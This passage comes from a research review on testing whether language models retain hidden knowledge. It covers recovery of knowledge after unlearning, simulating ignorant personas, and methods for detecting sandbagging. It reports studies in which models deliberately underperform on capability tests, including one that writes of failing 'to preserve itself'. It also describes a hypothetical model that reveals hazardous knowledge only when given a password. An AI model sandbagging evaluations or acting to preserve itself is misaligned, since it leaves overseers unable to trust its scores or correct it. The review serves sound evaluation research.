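| Original | 45 | 46 |
| Unlearned | 13 | 40 |
| Never-informed | 13 | 18 |

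All three models might now score 50 on the 50 retrained facts, which would not show what the unlearned model had kept. The held-out facts are more informative. On these, the never-informed model gained five correct answers despite having no stored facts to recover, perhaps because it learned the question format or that the correct option tends to be the longest. The unlearned model gained 27, far more than such learning can explain.

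Let h be the number of held-out facts that the unlearned model can now recall, and assume that it answers the others as well as the never-informed model does, at a rate of 18/50 or 0.36. Then:

h + 0.36(50 − h) = 40

which gives h of about 34. The same calculation for the original model gives about 44. Retraining therefore revealed roughly 34 of the 44 facts that the original model knew. The other ten may be gone, or this retraining may have failed to bring them out, so the identified set for the number still stored runs from 34 to 44.

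Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts divided by the original model's, both measured after retraining. Here it is 40/46, or 87 percent. Even the never-informed model would have a rate of 18/46, or 39 percent. A rate of 43 percent would therefore look like substantial hidden knowledge, but the unlearned model would reach it with 20 correct answers, only two more than the never-informed model.

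### What came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions on hazardous subjects from the WMDP benchmark. They applied gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to make the model unlearn the facts, then retrained it on 628 facts at a time and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent, the recovery rate was always at least 88 percent. Much of the knowledge of event years came back even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25 percent.

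A fourth set consisted of random birthdays for invented people. The researchers had to teach the model these birthdays first, so they could run the comparison with a model that had never learned them. After retraining, such a model reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy. Guessing gives 25 percent, and a score a few points higher is unsurprising because the researchers kept the best result across several training settings. Knowing some of the birthdays therefore gave almost no help in predicting the others.

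On the birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give about 25 percent if the original model were nearly always right, so little or nothing had been recovered with those two methods.

The first version of Deeb and Roger's experiment gave the opposite result. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, explains that a reviewer noticed duplicate names with different birthdays in the dataset. On the corrected data, unlearning appeared to have removed the facts. The post warns that tests that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look better than it is.

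It is unclear why the birthdays were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. A commenter on the post suggests instead that random facts are stored in isolation, so retraining on some of them would not recover the others even if the model still stored them. The reply is that the exact years of historical events also seem isolated, yet retraining recovered them.

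### Whether retraining teaches or reveals

Facts that seem independent may share patterns, so training a model on some of them can help it answer questions about others. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. The model then did significantly better on held-out questions, although it could not have known about these authors before the fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns shared by the questions. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

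Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depends on how the answers are scored. On a hazardous-biology test, retrained models largely regained the original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered much less consistently when they compared the probabilities of the answers' full wording. Picking the right letter may take less knowledge than writing the answer. The researchers recommend that evaluators limit and report how much new information a test gives the model.

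Their result casts some doubt on the 88 percent figure, because Deeb and Roger had no comparison model that had never learned the facts from the original training. The figure depends on the facts in each set being independent, which is plausible for exact years but less so for exam questions, although Deeb and Roger sorted the questions into separate subject areas to reduce the overlap.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) test whether image classifiers can relearn a forgotten class. They retrain without real images, because labelled examples of the class could teach it from scratch, and they run the same procedure on a matched network that was never trained on the class. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of them allowed more than occurred in the matched network.

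A commenter on the post raises a different doubt, that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap of just the right shape, which a little retraining on related material would quickly fill. The reply is that someone who wanted the information could use the gap in the same way. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, too, the parameters still carry information about the held-out facts if those facts can be reconstructed from the gap but not from the retraining material alone.

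### Newer methods

*Unlearning That Lasts* introduces JensUn, a method that trains a model to reply "No idea" to questions about the facts it is meant to forget, while keeping its other answers close to the original model's. Singh and colleagues compared JensUn with older methods by retraining each unlearned model on unrelated material. In the model unlearned with gradient difference, an older method, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2 to 51 percent. The unrelated material could not have taught those facts, so at least two thirds of what the original model knew must have been hidden rather than removed. In the model unlearned with JensUn, accuracy rose only from 0 to 3 percent.

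Retraining on the retain set instead, which was closer in subject and style, raised the same JensUn model's score to 23 percent. Doubling the amount of unlearning reduced this to 3 percent.

JensUn also did well with held-out facts. The 100 facts covered five topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. After retraining on two topics, accuracy on the other three was 5 percent. It rose to 15 percent when retraining lasted five times as long, still far below the original 76 percent. Learning about Salem is unlikely to teach a model much about Challenger, so some of that 15 percent was probably hidden knowledge. Ren and colleagues would class JensUn as suppression because it trains the model on a fixed refusal, yet it resisted recovery better than methods designed to remove knowledge, so a method's design is a poor guide to its effect on a model.

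*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used an unlearning method called JensUn++ to train three models, including the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, to forget four topics one after another. It reports that the forgotten facts did not resurface. All three models are small by current standards.

Older unlearning methods keep failing to remove knowledge completely. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds consistent evidence that a small part of the forgotten material can bring back much of the rest. Some models instead avoid the subject even when the prompt contains relevant information. This avoidance suggests something other than ignorance, because a model that had never learned the subject could have used the information in the prompt. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that models can recover forgotten content after training on harmless text that doesn't contain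 it, and identifies similar sentence structure as a hidden cause.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a baseline that older tests of relearning speed lacked, a model that had never learned the facts. When retrained on the forgotten facts, models that had unlearned by gradient ascent or by training on "I don't know" recovered rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed recovery but did not match the baseline. The baseline model's answers still had an overlap score of 0.38 out of 1 with the correct ones, so an unlearned model that scored near zero would not imitate ignorance well.

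### When recovery fails

Facts that one recovery attempt fails to bring back may still be recoverable by another. If Singh and colleagues had retrained the first JensUn model only on unrelated material, it would have seemed to have almost no hidden knowledge left. RMU's score also rose only slightly in that test, from 12 to 14 percent, but Deeb and Roger retrained an RMU model on other forgotten facts and recovered most of what it had hidden. The two studies used different models and facts, but the weakness of retraining on unrelated material as a test could easily explain part of the difference.

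Deeb and Roger say that their test could miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because recovering one would not recover the others. The test could also miss knowledge if the model resisted retraining. They examined a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult and recovered the knowledge after trying a wide range of training settings. The post describes a worse hypothetical case, a model that resists all retraining and gives hazardous answers only when the prompt contains a secret password. The test would not recover the knowledge, even though the model still had it. Evaluators who retrain models they suspect of sandbagging face the same limit.

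Failure to recover knowledge is stronger evidence of removal if the same test has recovered knowledge that the researchers hid themselves. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then carried out unlearning only in the second half, so the layers that stored the birthdays did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. Because retraining can recover hidden birthdays, removal is the more likely explanation for those that did not come back in the main experiment. They could still have been hidden in a way that this check did not imitate.

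### Where hiding is enough

Ren and colleagues argue that many products don't need knowledge to be removed, as long as the model no longer reproduces it in the uses its developer expects. Hiding knowledge also tends to damage the rest of the model less than removing it. Some methods leave the parameters unchanged and check each request against a list of forgotten material, so the developer can add items without further training. But Ren and colleagues note that data protection law can require actual deletion.

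Deeb and Roger agree that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. They still prefer to aim for removal, because it would protect against prompts that evaluators did not anticipate. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, and they have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist clever ones.

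## Answering as someone who does not know

A model can give uninformed answers without any further training if a prompt asks it to play someone who lacks the information. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, trace this ability to the training text, which comes from many speakers with different beliefs and goals. Write c for the conversation so far, u for the next remark, and z for the state of whoever is speaking, including what they believe. The probability of a remark is then an average over the possible speakers:

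p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The context makes some speakers more likely than others. A diary entry from 2015 was probably written by someone who expected Britain to stay in the European Union, so a model continuing it may predict that Britain will stay, without using the result of the 2016 referendum.

Fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant seems to weaken this ability. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions. The pretrained models assigned roughly the same probability to people's real remarks as to their own output, while the fine-tuned versions assigned a much lower probability to the real remarks.

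### What a convincing wrong answer requires

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so the designer of a simulated pupil has to specify what the pupil knows and which misconceptions cause its errors. The pupil should then apply each misconception wherever it is relevant and otherwise perform at a normal level for its ability.

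Answering as someone who does not know also requires knowledge of which errors are typical. According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models are moderately good at predicting which wrong answer students choose most often, but poor at predicting which they choose least often. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) finds that models are much worse at simulating students' errors than at reasoning correctly.

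The newest models simulate a novice's misconception well when the prompt describes it. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, gave 13 models 60 questions about short programs. One program checks whether a list has any items and reads the first item only if it does. The list is empty, so the program skips that step and prints "safe". A student who thinks Python always evaluates both conditions would predict an error message.

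Claude Opus 5 answered all 60 questions correctly when asked to solve them. When told to assume a misconception, it chose the matching wrong answer 96.7 percent of the time. Qwen3-coder, a model fine-tuned on programming, did so only 45 percent of the time and usually gave the correct answer instead. Its written reasoning started from the misconception but then switched to solving the problem.

Some requests for wrong answers lead a model to work out the right one, although it can also apply a misconception without doing so. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to play a seventh-grader and explain how the pupil had reached a particular wrong answer. On a problem about plastic spoons, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the correct answer, 10, and then added a step to turn it into the pupil's answer, 4.

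A model may also need to know the right answers to get a very low score. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer four-option questions at a set percentage of their ability. Claude Opus 5 normally scored 97 percent. It scored 98 percent when asked for 60 percent of its ability, 22 percent when asked for 40, and 1 percent when asked for 20. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so a score of 1 percent means the model was avoiding answers it knew. The drop from 98 to 22 also shows that the model was poor at aiming for a score in between.

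Simulated pupils more often fail by knowing too much. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, each with at least one departure from the pupil's assigned profile. In a third-grade subtraction exercise, 66.9 percent of the departures showed knowledge or methods the pupil was not supposed to have.

Xu and colleagues then repeated the teachers' remarks that had led to such slips. GPT-5.3-chat broke the subtraction pupil's profile again 61.7 percent of the time when it received the remark on its own, and 88.3 percent of the time when the remark followed the original conversation. A tester who asks only isolated questions could therefore overestimate how well a model stays in character.

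### Cooperative and strategic role-play

Role-play is cooperative when the model plays an uninformed person because someone asked it to. It is strategic, and a form of sandbagging, when the model does so because of the consequences its score would have. For example, a model might imitate a weaker one in a safety test because a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

Role-play that a user requests and role-play that a model chooses in order to sandbag can produce exactly the same answers. A teacher might ask a model to imitate a pupil who gets 60 percent of a test right, and a sandbagging model might choose to imitate the same pupil. In both cases, the answers depend on how the model represents the pupil, and that representation need not include why the model is imitating the pupil.

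Cooperative role-play should end when the tester withdraws the request, whereas strategic role-play should end when the model no longer expects a high score to have bad consequences. Safety evaluators have reason to distinguish the two because strategic role-play can occur without anyone asking for it. Forecasters have little reason to, since neither kind gives them the model's own forecast.

### Scenes that differ only in the hidden fact

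A tester can't find out how a model would answer if Britain had voted to stay in the EU, because the real result appears throughout its training data. But if the hidden fact is in the prompt, the tester can change it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, did this in 480 short scenes.

In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The model plays a character who overhears them but doesn't understand Spanish. It receives the Spanish sentence and a record of the languages the character knows. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version that differs only in the object and the place.

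The measure, net use, is the percentage of replies that name the scene's own object or place, minus the percentage that name the twin's. If 70 of 100 replies name the scene's own and 4 name the twin's, net use is 66 percentage points. A character who guessed without using the hidden fact would name both equally often on average, so lucky guesses cancel out.

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models (those with public parameters), each with at most 40 billion parameters. Net use was 66.7 points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points when the character couldn't hear it. When noise replaced the speech, only 0.3 percent of replies named the object or place.

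Most of the models correctly identified what their characters could perceive. When asked out of character whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 were right in at least 87 percent of scenes. Net use was still 68.4 points in the scenes where the models answered correctly. One character mentioned an envelope, complained of not understanding a word, and then mentioned a parking lot. Misreading explains more of the 72.2 points of net use for unheard speech, because two models often failed to recognize that the character couldn't hear it.

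The models also used hidden actions (net use of 60.6 points) and private messages (72.0 points) in a later set of scenes. In four models, moving the hidden object shifted the character's choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points.

### The same boundary in another format

Five of six proprietary models rarely used the hidden speech. They still repeated what the character was allowed to know in about 99 percent of replies, so refusing to answer does not explain the low use. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points for foreign speech, which fell to 3 with high reasoning effort.

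Zhang had written the scenes in two formats and noticed that some models leaked much more in the first. So he took second-format scenes with unheard speech and gave them the first format's general instructions, character description, layout and question. The table gives net use in percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large open-weight model outside the group of 11.

| Model | First format, foreign speech | First format, unheard speech | Second format, unheard speech | Second format after the changes |
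|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

In some of the smaller models, a single change was enough to raise net use sharply. It rose from 0 to 62 points in Gemma-4-31B when only the layout of the scene record changed, and from 9 to 68 points in Qwen3.8-27B when only the character description changed. The character couldn't hear the speech in either version, so good results in one format are weak evidence of good results in another.

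The leak stopped when the model received only what its character could observe. If the character couldn't see where Alex had put an object, the model was told only that Alex appeared to put something away. Across the 11 models, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. The models were less reliable when asked to do this filtering themselves. When Qwen3.8-27B filtered a scene in Japanese, it kept only the fact that someone had spoken, even if the character understood the language.

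### When the answer does not move

If a model's replies change systematically with the hidden fact, the fact must have influenced them, because nothing else in the scene changed. This rules out restriction as an explanation. Replies that stay the same are harder to interpret.

Suppose the character says "I didn't catch that" in both versions. The model may not have used the speech at all, may have had the content available but suppressed it, or may have predicted what someone out of earshot would say. A game designer would be happy with any of these, but they could lead to different replies when the companion asks something else.

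Comparison with the twin would reveal a cruder kind of suppression, in which the character always avoids the true place. Zhang used 12 places, so a character who did this and chose evenly among the other 11 would name the twin's place about 9 percent of the time. If the score counted only places, net use would be about −9 points. The proprietary models' lowest result was −0.2, so there is no sign that they routinely did this.

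A character might become evasive whenever the prompt contains a secret, even if the content of the secret has no effect. To check for this, a tester would also need a version of the scene in which nobody says anything. The average effect could also be near zero because a model leaked the fact in some scenes and avoided it in others.

### Telling a model to ignore a fact and leaving it out

When the fact a model is told to ignore is in the prompt, a tester can delete it and see how the model answers without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this method to measure how closely a model's answers when told to ignore a fact match its answers when the fact is absent. They gave 65 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without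 the person's race and gender.

Each answer's score was its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". Including race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 units. A shift of that size from even odds would make one answer 98 percent likely.

Christian and Mazor then asked the models to estimate what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. This moved both models' answers further from those they gave when the details were missing. The average difference rose from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen. The instruction did reduce some of the average differences between groups, so a tester who looked only at group averages might have concluded that it worked.

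Leaving a redacted version of the case in the conversation beside the original didn't solve the problem, as GPT-4.1's answers were still 7.25 units away on average. Sending the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model and showing that copy's answer to the first copy did work, and both models usually adopted the answer.

In a second experiment, the models had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favored the user by an average of 9.34 units. When the user told it not to be biased in their favor, it favored the other person by 5.94 units, so it was still using the information about which person was the user.

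### Real products and invented ones

Because a tester can't delete a fact that a model learned in training, one alternative is to compare the model's answers about real items with its answers about invented ones. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five GPT and Gemini models to play survey respondents and rate obscure products and organizations from 1 to 7. The researchers paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar name, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the models claimed to recognize.

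The study used three conditions to establish that a respondent didn't know an item. In one, the prompt stated that the respondent had never heard of it. In the other two, the model had to say, in character, whether the respondent knew the item, either before or after rating it, and the analysis kept only the ratings where the answer was no. The table shows how much higher the respondents rated the real items than their twins.

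| How the test established ignorance | Items with a good record | Items with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt stated it | +0.324 | +0.077 |
| The respondent said so before rating | +0.391 | +0.093 |
| The respondent said so after rating | +0.467 | +0.096 |

In a separate check of two of the models, with 96 questions to each, respondents who were told they had never heard of a real item never claimed to know it. The ratings still favored real items with a good record, so a respondent's denial is not enough to show that the model's knowledge has no effect.

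The average difference for items with a bad record is small because it combines two opposite results. The real items scored 0.359 lower than their twins for household chemicals and food additives, where the question was more directly about the documented hazard. They scored 0.438 higher for brands and civic organizations, where the questions were less direct, such as how likely the respondent was to buy from a company.

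Lee and colleagues suggest that two influences are at work. A familiar name may raise the rating whatever the item's record, while the record pushes the rating up or down. If each influence is equally strong for good and bad items, half the sum of the two differences measures familiarity and half the gap between them measures the record. For household chemicals, the differences were +0.285 and −0.565:

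Familiarity: (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

Record: (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425

For brands, the value is +0.568 for familiarity and −0.063 for the record. The researchers divided the items this way only after seeing that the average was near zero, so the pattern needs a new test.

Rating an invented twin is also an imperfect substitute for testing a model that never learned about the real item. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might still trust it more than "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is a familiar word. Part of the difference may be a reasonable guess from the name, and the study included no people who didn't know the items. The effect is also modest compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when the models played experts who could use their knowledge.

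### Accuracy lost to the role itself

Playing a character can lower accuracy even when the character should know the answer. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, asked four models about US presidents. The models answered every question correctly when asked directly. They then answered as 100 historical figures, and should have declined questions about presidents after the figure's death.

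The models seldom declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7 percent of the later questions, and it often gave the answer anyway. Playing Marie Curie, the model said that she didn't know who the 46th president was, then that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden.

The models also made new mistakes on the questions they didn't decline. Accuracy on those questions fell from 100 to about 92 percent for three of the models and only slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also fell when the models played living public figures, who could have known the answers.

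To look for a cause, Bai and colleagues trained a linear formula to estimate the year in question from a model's internal activations. For Llama, the typical error rose from 2.6 years without role-play to 10.8 years with it, although the order of the years stayed nearly the same. They conclude that role-play causes the mistakes by shifting the model's representation of time.

A second set of questions makes that explanation less certain. On yes/no questions about when artworks came out, role-play reduced Llama's accuracy from 85.0 to 38.6 percent, but the typical error in the year estimates rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years. An increase that small seems unlikely to account for the drop in accuracy. The role may also have made the model favor one of the two answers.

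A stricter prompt required the models to check the year of each event against the year of the character's death. Llama then declined far more of the later questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered fell by another 6.5 points. Control questions about permitted events would reveal such a loss under a date instruction. If accuracy on them fell from 98 to 90 percent, about 8 of the 38 points lost in the referendum-era test could be a side effect of the instruction.

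### Evidence about motive

Researchers have tried to identify strategic underperformance by reading what models write before they answer. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, gave models test documents warning that a high score would lead developers to remove the models' abilities. Chaudhary then compared the intention stated in the models' reasoning with the answer they submitted, on questions that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B had answered correctly without the warning.

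When the models stated an intention to fail at simple arithmetic, they nearly always carried it out. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini's reasoning showed such an intention in 489 cases, but it gave the right answer in 382. In one, it wrote that it would choose $25,300 to preserve itself and then submitted the correct answer, $23,000. Chaudhary concludes that the model's knowledge overrode its plan.

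The 382 cases may overstate how often models intended to fail. The automatic classifier counted a trace as intending to fail if it showed either strategic behavior or awareness of being tested, and a trace can show that awareness without any plan to fail.

Chaudhary also replaced the reasoning behind 2,419 wrong answers with the reasoning the same model had written without the threat. In 99.3 percent of cases, the original reasoning had shown signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. He takes this as evidence that the models were acting on a genuine strategy. But the replacement reasoning often stated the right answer outright, so a model would probably have given it whatever its original motive. The experiment shows that the answer follows from the written reasoning, but not why the model wrote it.

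It's also possible that the models were just following the prompt. Chaudhary gives three arguments against this:

- **A simple threat had little effect.** The first version of the warning hardly changed the scores. However, it described a penalty for scoring high without ordering the model to score low, while at least one of the more effective versions told the model not to exceed 10 percent.
- **The models wrote about protecting themselves.** The effective prompts were full of the same language, so a model playing a threatened machine might have written much the same.
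- **The models failed more readily on easy tasks.** An obedient model would show this pattern too if it found some tasks harder to fail on purpose.

*Propensities Please* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the questions the same and changing what the model is told about the test. Kimi K2.6 answered ordinary data-analysis questions that the prompt presented as a test for dangerous abilities, and it deliberately underperformed on 43 percent of them. After further training on documents that described the test as real and high scores as having bad consequences, the figure rose to 96 percent. When the prompt did not present the questions as a test for dangerous abilities, the model never sandbagged, before or after the training.

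This is good evidence that the expected consequences affected the model's performance, but weaker evidence about whether the model had goals of its own. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) questions whether "pretending" is the right word for a system without a single identity. Kimi may have learned from the documents how an AI in that situation would behave and then played that role. The score is equally misleading to a safety evaluator whether Kimi had its own goals or was playing a role.

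## What the pattern of wrong answers can and cannot reveal

A total score does not show which questions a model missed or which wrong options it chose. These details can sometimes reveal that the model knew the answers. Psychologists already use such details to test whether people are faking memory loss.

### The forced-choice test

Each question in a forced-choice test offers two answers, one of them correct, and the examinee has to pick one, even by guessing. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the questions right. A much lower score suggests that the examinee recognized the correct answers and avoided them.

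Suppose an examinee gets 35 of 100 questions right. For someone who guesses every time, the number of correct answers, X, follows a binomial distribution, so:

P(X ≤ 35) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 35)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 100 questions right. Only about one guesser in 570 would do this badly, so guessing is a poor explanation of the score.

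The test's specificity is the share of genuine cases that it clears, and its sensitivity is the share of feigned cases that it detects. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, put specificity in laboratory studies at around 95 percent and sensitivity at only 40 to 60 percent. Suppose 20 of 100 examinees are feigning and the test detects half of them. At 95 percent specificity, it also flags 4 of the 80 genuine cases. A flagged examinee then has a 71 percent chance of feigning (10 out of 14). Of the 86 who pass, 10 are feigning, so a pass only lowers the probability of feigning from 20 to 12 percent.

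Sensitivity is low because many people figure out how the test works. In the studies that Orthey and colleagues review, about 40 percent of participants said they had chosen wrong answers, but 45 to 50 percent had mixed right and wrong answers to score near chance.

People are bad at inventing random sequences. They switch between two options about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. Orthey and colleagues asked 73 students to feign red-green colour blindness over 100 trials, and compared them with simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, the number of switches between right and wrong answers made a randomly chosen student look more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser 69 percent of the time. The total score did so only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

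This method would not work on a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation. The model has no access to its earlier answers, so the order of the questions does not affect its answers. If it gave each option a probability of one half, it would switch between options as often as a series of coin flips switches between heads and tails.

### What an uninformed respondent would score

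A score below chance implies knowledge only if an uninformed person has no reason to prefer the wrong answer. Memory tests can meet this condition. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the examinee looks at 50 line drawings and then tries to pick each one out of a pair. Someone who has forgotten the drawings has no particular reason to favor the new drawing in a pair.

Forecasting questions often don't meet the condition, because many concern surprising events. An honest forecaster with only a 40 percent chance of being right on each of 100 independent questions would score 35 or lower about 18 percent of the time. Such a score would therefore be weak evidence that the forecaster knew the outcomes.

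Clinicians also use cut-offs above chance. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, a score of 45 or less out of 50 on the later parts of the memory test is a reason for suspicion. The test looks harder than it is, so people who feign memory loss wrongly assume that genuine patients would fail it. This cut-off can detect people who score well above chance, but setting it requires knowing how genuine patients perform.

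A very low score can also come from a mistake by the tester. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends setting both a lower and an upper limit on the scores that guessing would produce in hearing tests. A score below the lower limit could indicate feigned deafness or a systematic technical error. With a language model, a grading program could produce such a low score by using the wrong answer key after the options were reordered.

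The score of 60 out of 100 in the referendum-era example is above chance, so this test gives no sign of deliberate errors. A model that knew 98 of the outcomes would need to miss only 38 of them on purpose to score 60, but at least 57 to score 41 or lower, which is roughly where guessing becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Small models that underperform on request

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) after preregistering the hypotheses and analysis. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of prompt, giving 24,000 answers in all. Each question had ten options, so chance accuracy was 10 percent.

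One prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answers as before to between 61 and 89 percent of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed more of its answers, but did so by favoring the middle of the list, choosing option E 31.8 percent of the time and F 26.1 percent.

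The models were better at avoiding the right answers when Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4 percent in economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0 percent in economics and psychology. Qwen got about 4 of 167 questions right. Random guessing would produce a score that low or lower about once in 7,000 attempts. Both models could therefore use knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them, although the instruction to underperform didn't make them do so. Llama's accuracy never fell below chance, even when it was asked for the least likely option.

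To check whether Llama's preference for E and F came from the questions rather than from the letters, Cacioli moved every option to a new letter and repeated the test in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E for 51.2 percent of the questions before the change and 49.9 percent after it. But when individual questions were compared, Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3 percent, chose the same option under its new letter on 19.7 percent, and did neither on 43.0 percent. Cacioli had required more than half to keep the same letter, so the registered test was inconclusive.

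Llama answered 72.1 percent of the questions correctly when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A. A model that ignored the content would have chosen E equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its accuracy at E would have been about 50 percent. Llama's higher accuracy at E therefore shows that its knowledge still affected its answers and made it more likely to choose the right one, whereas suppression would have made it less likely to do so.

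A model told to suppress correct answers can also produce results that look like ignorance. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to identify the answer most likely to be correct and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9 percent of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 87.4 percent. Their scores were 9.9 and 12.8 percent, close to chance. Both models also chose I every time when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. Perhaps they couldn't follow the two-step instruction, although Cacioli lists several other possible causes.

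A model can strongly prefer one letter and still use the content of the questions. Under the ordinary instruction to underperform, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same letter 64.3 percent of the time, but it was still more likely to be right on questions it had answered correctly without the instruction.

The models in all three studies are small and old by current standards, and they had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer models can avoid correct answers much more effectively. Claude Opus 5 scored 1 percent on four-option questions when told to do badly, which the below-chance test would easily catch. But a more capable model might also spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters or miss just enough questions to keep its score plausible. Cacioli warns that checking for favored letters may become less useful as models become more sophisticated, and that nobody knows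 how often the check would flag a model that isn't sandbagging.

### Missing easy questions and passing hard ones

Even a plausible total can come from an implausible set of mistakes. Teachers would be suspicious of a pupil who solved the hardest problems in a test but missed the easiest. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, makes this suspicion measurable. It gives every examinee an ability θ and every question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong examinees from weak ones:

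P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An examinee with ability 0 answers two questions with discrimination 2, one easy (b = −1) and one hard (b = 1). The probability of passing is 0.88 for the easy question and 0.12 for the hard one. The probability of passing only the easy question is therefore 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78, while that of passing only the hard one is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014. Both results give a total of one out of two, but passing only the easy question is about 55 times as likely.

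Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated these quantities from the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. A pass usually meant refusing a harmful request. The researchers then used a system message to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, this instruction applied only to one category of request or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary models, the researchers detected at least 80 percent of these selective cases.

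A model that behaved cautiously on every question was harder to detect because its answers resembled those of a model that is always cautious. To notice the change, an evaluator would need an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. The experiment made models look safer rather than less knowledgeable, so its detection rate may not apply to tests of knowledge.

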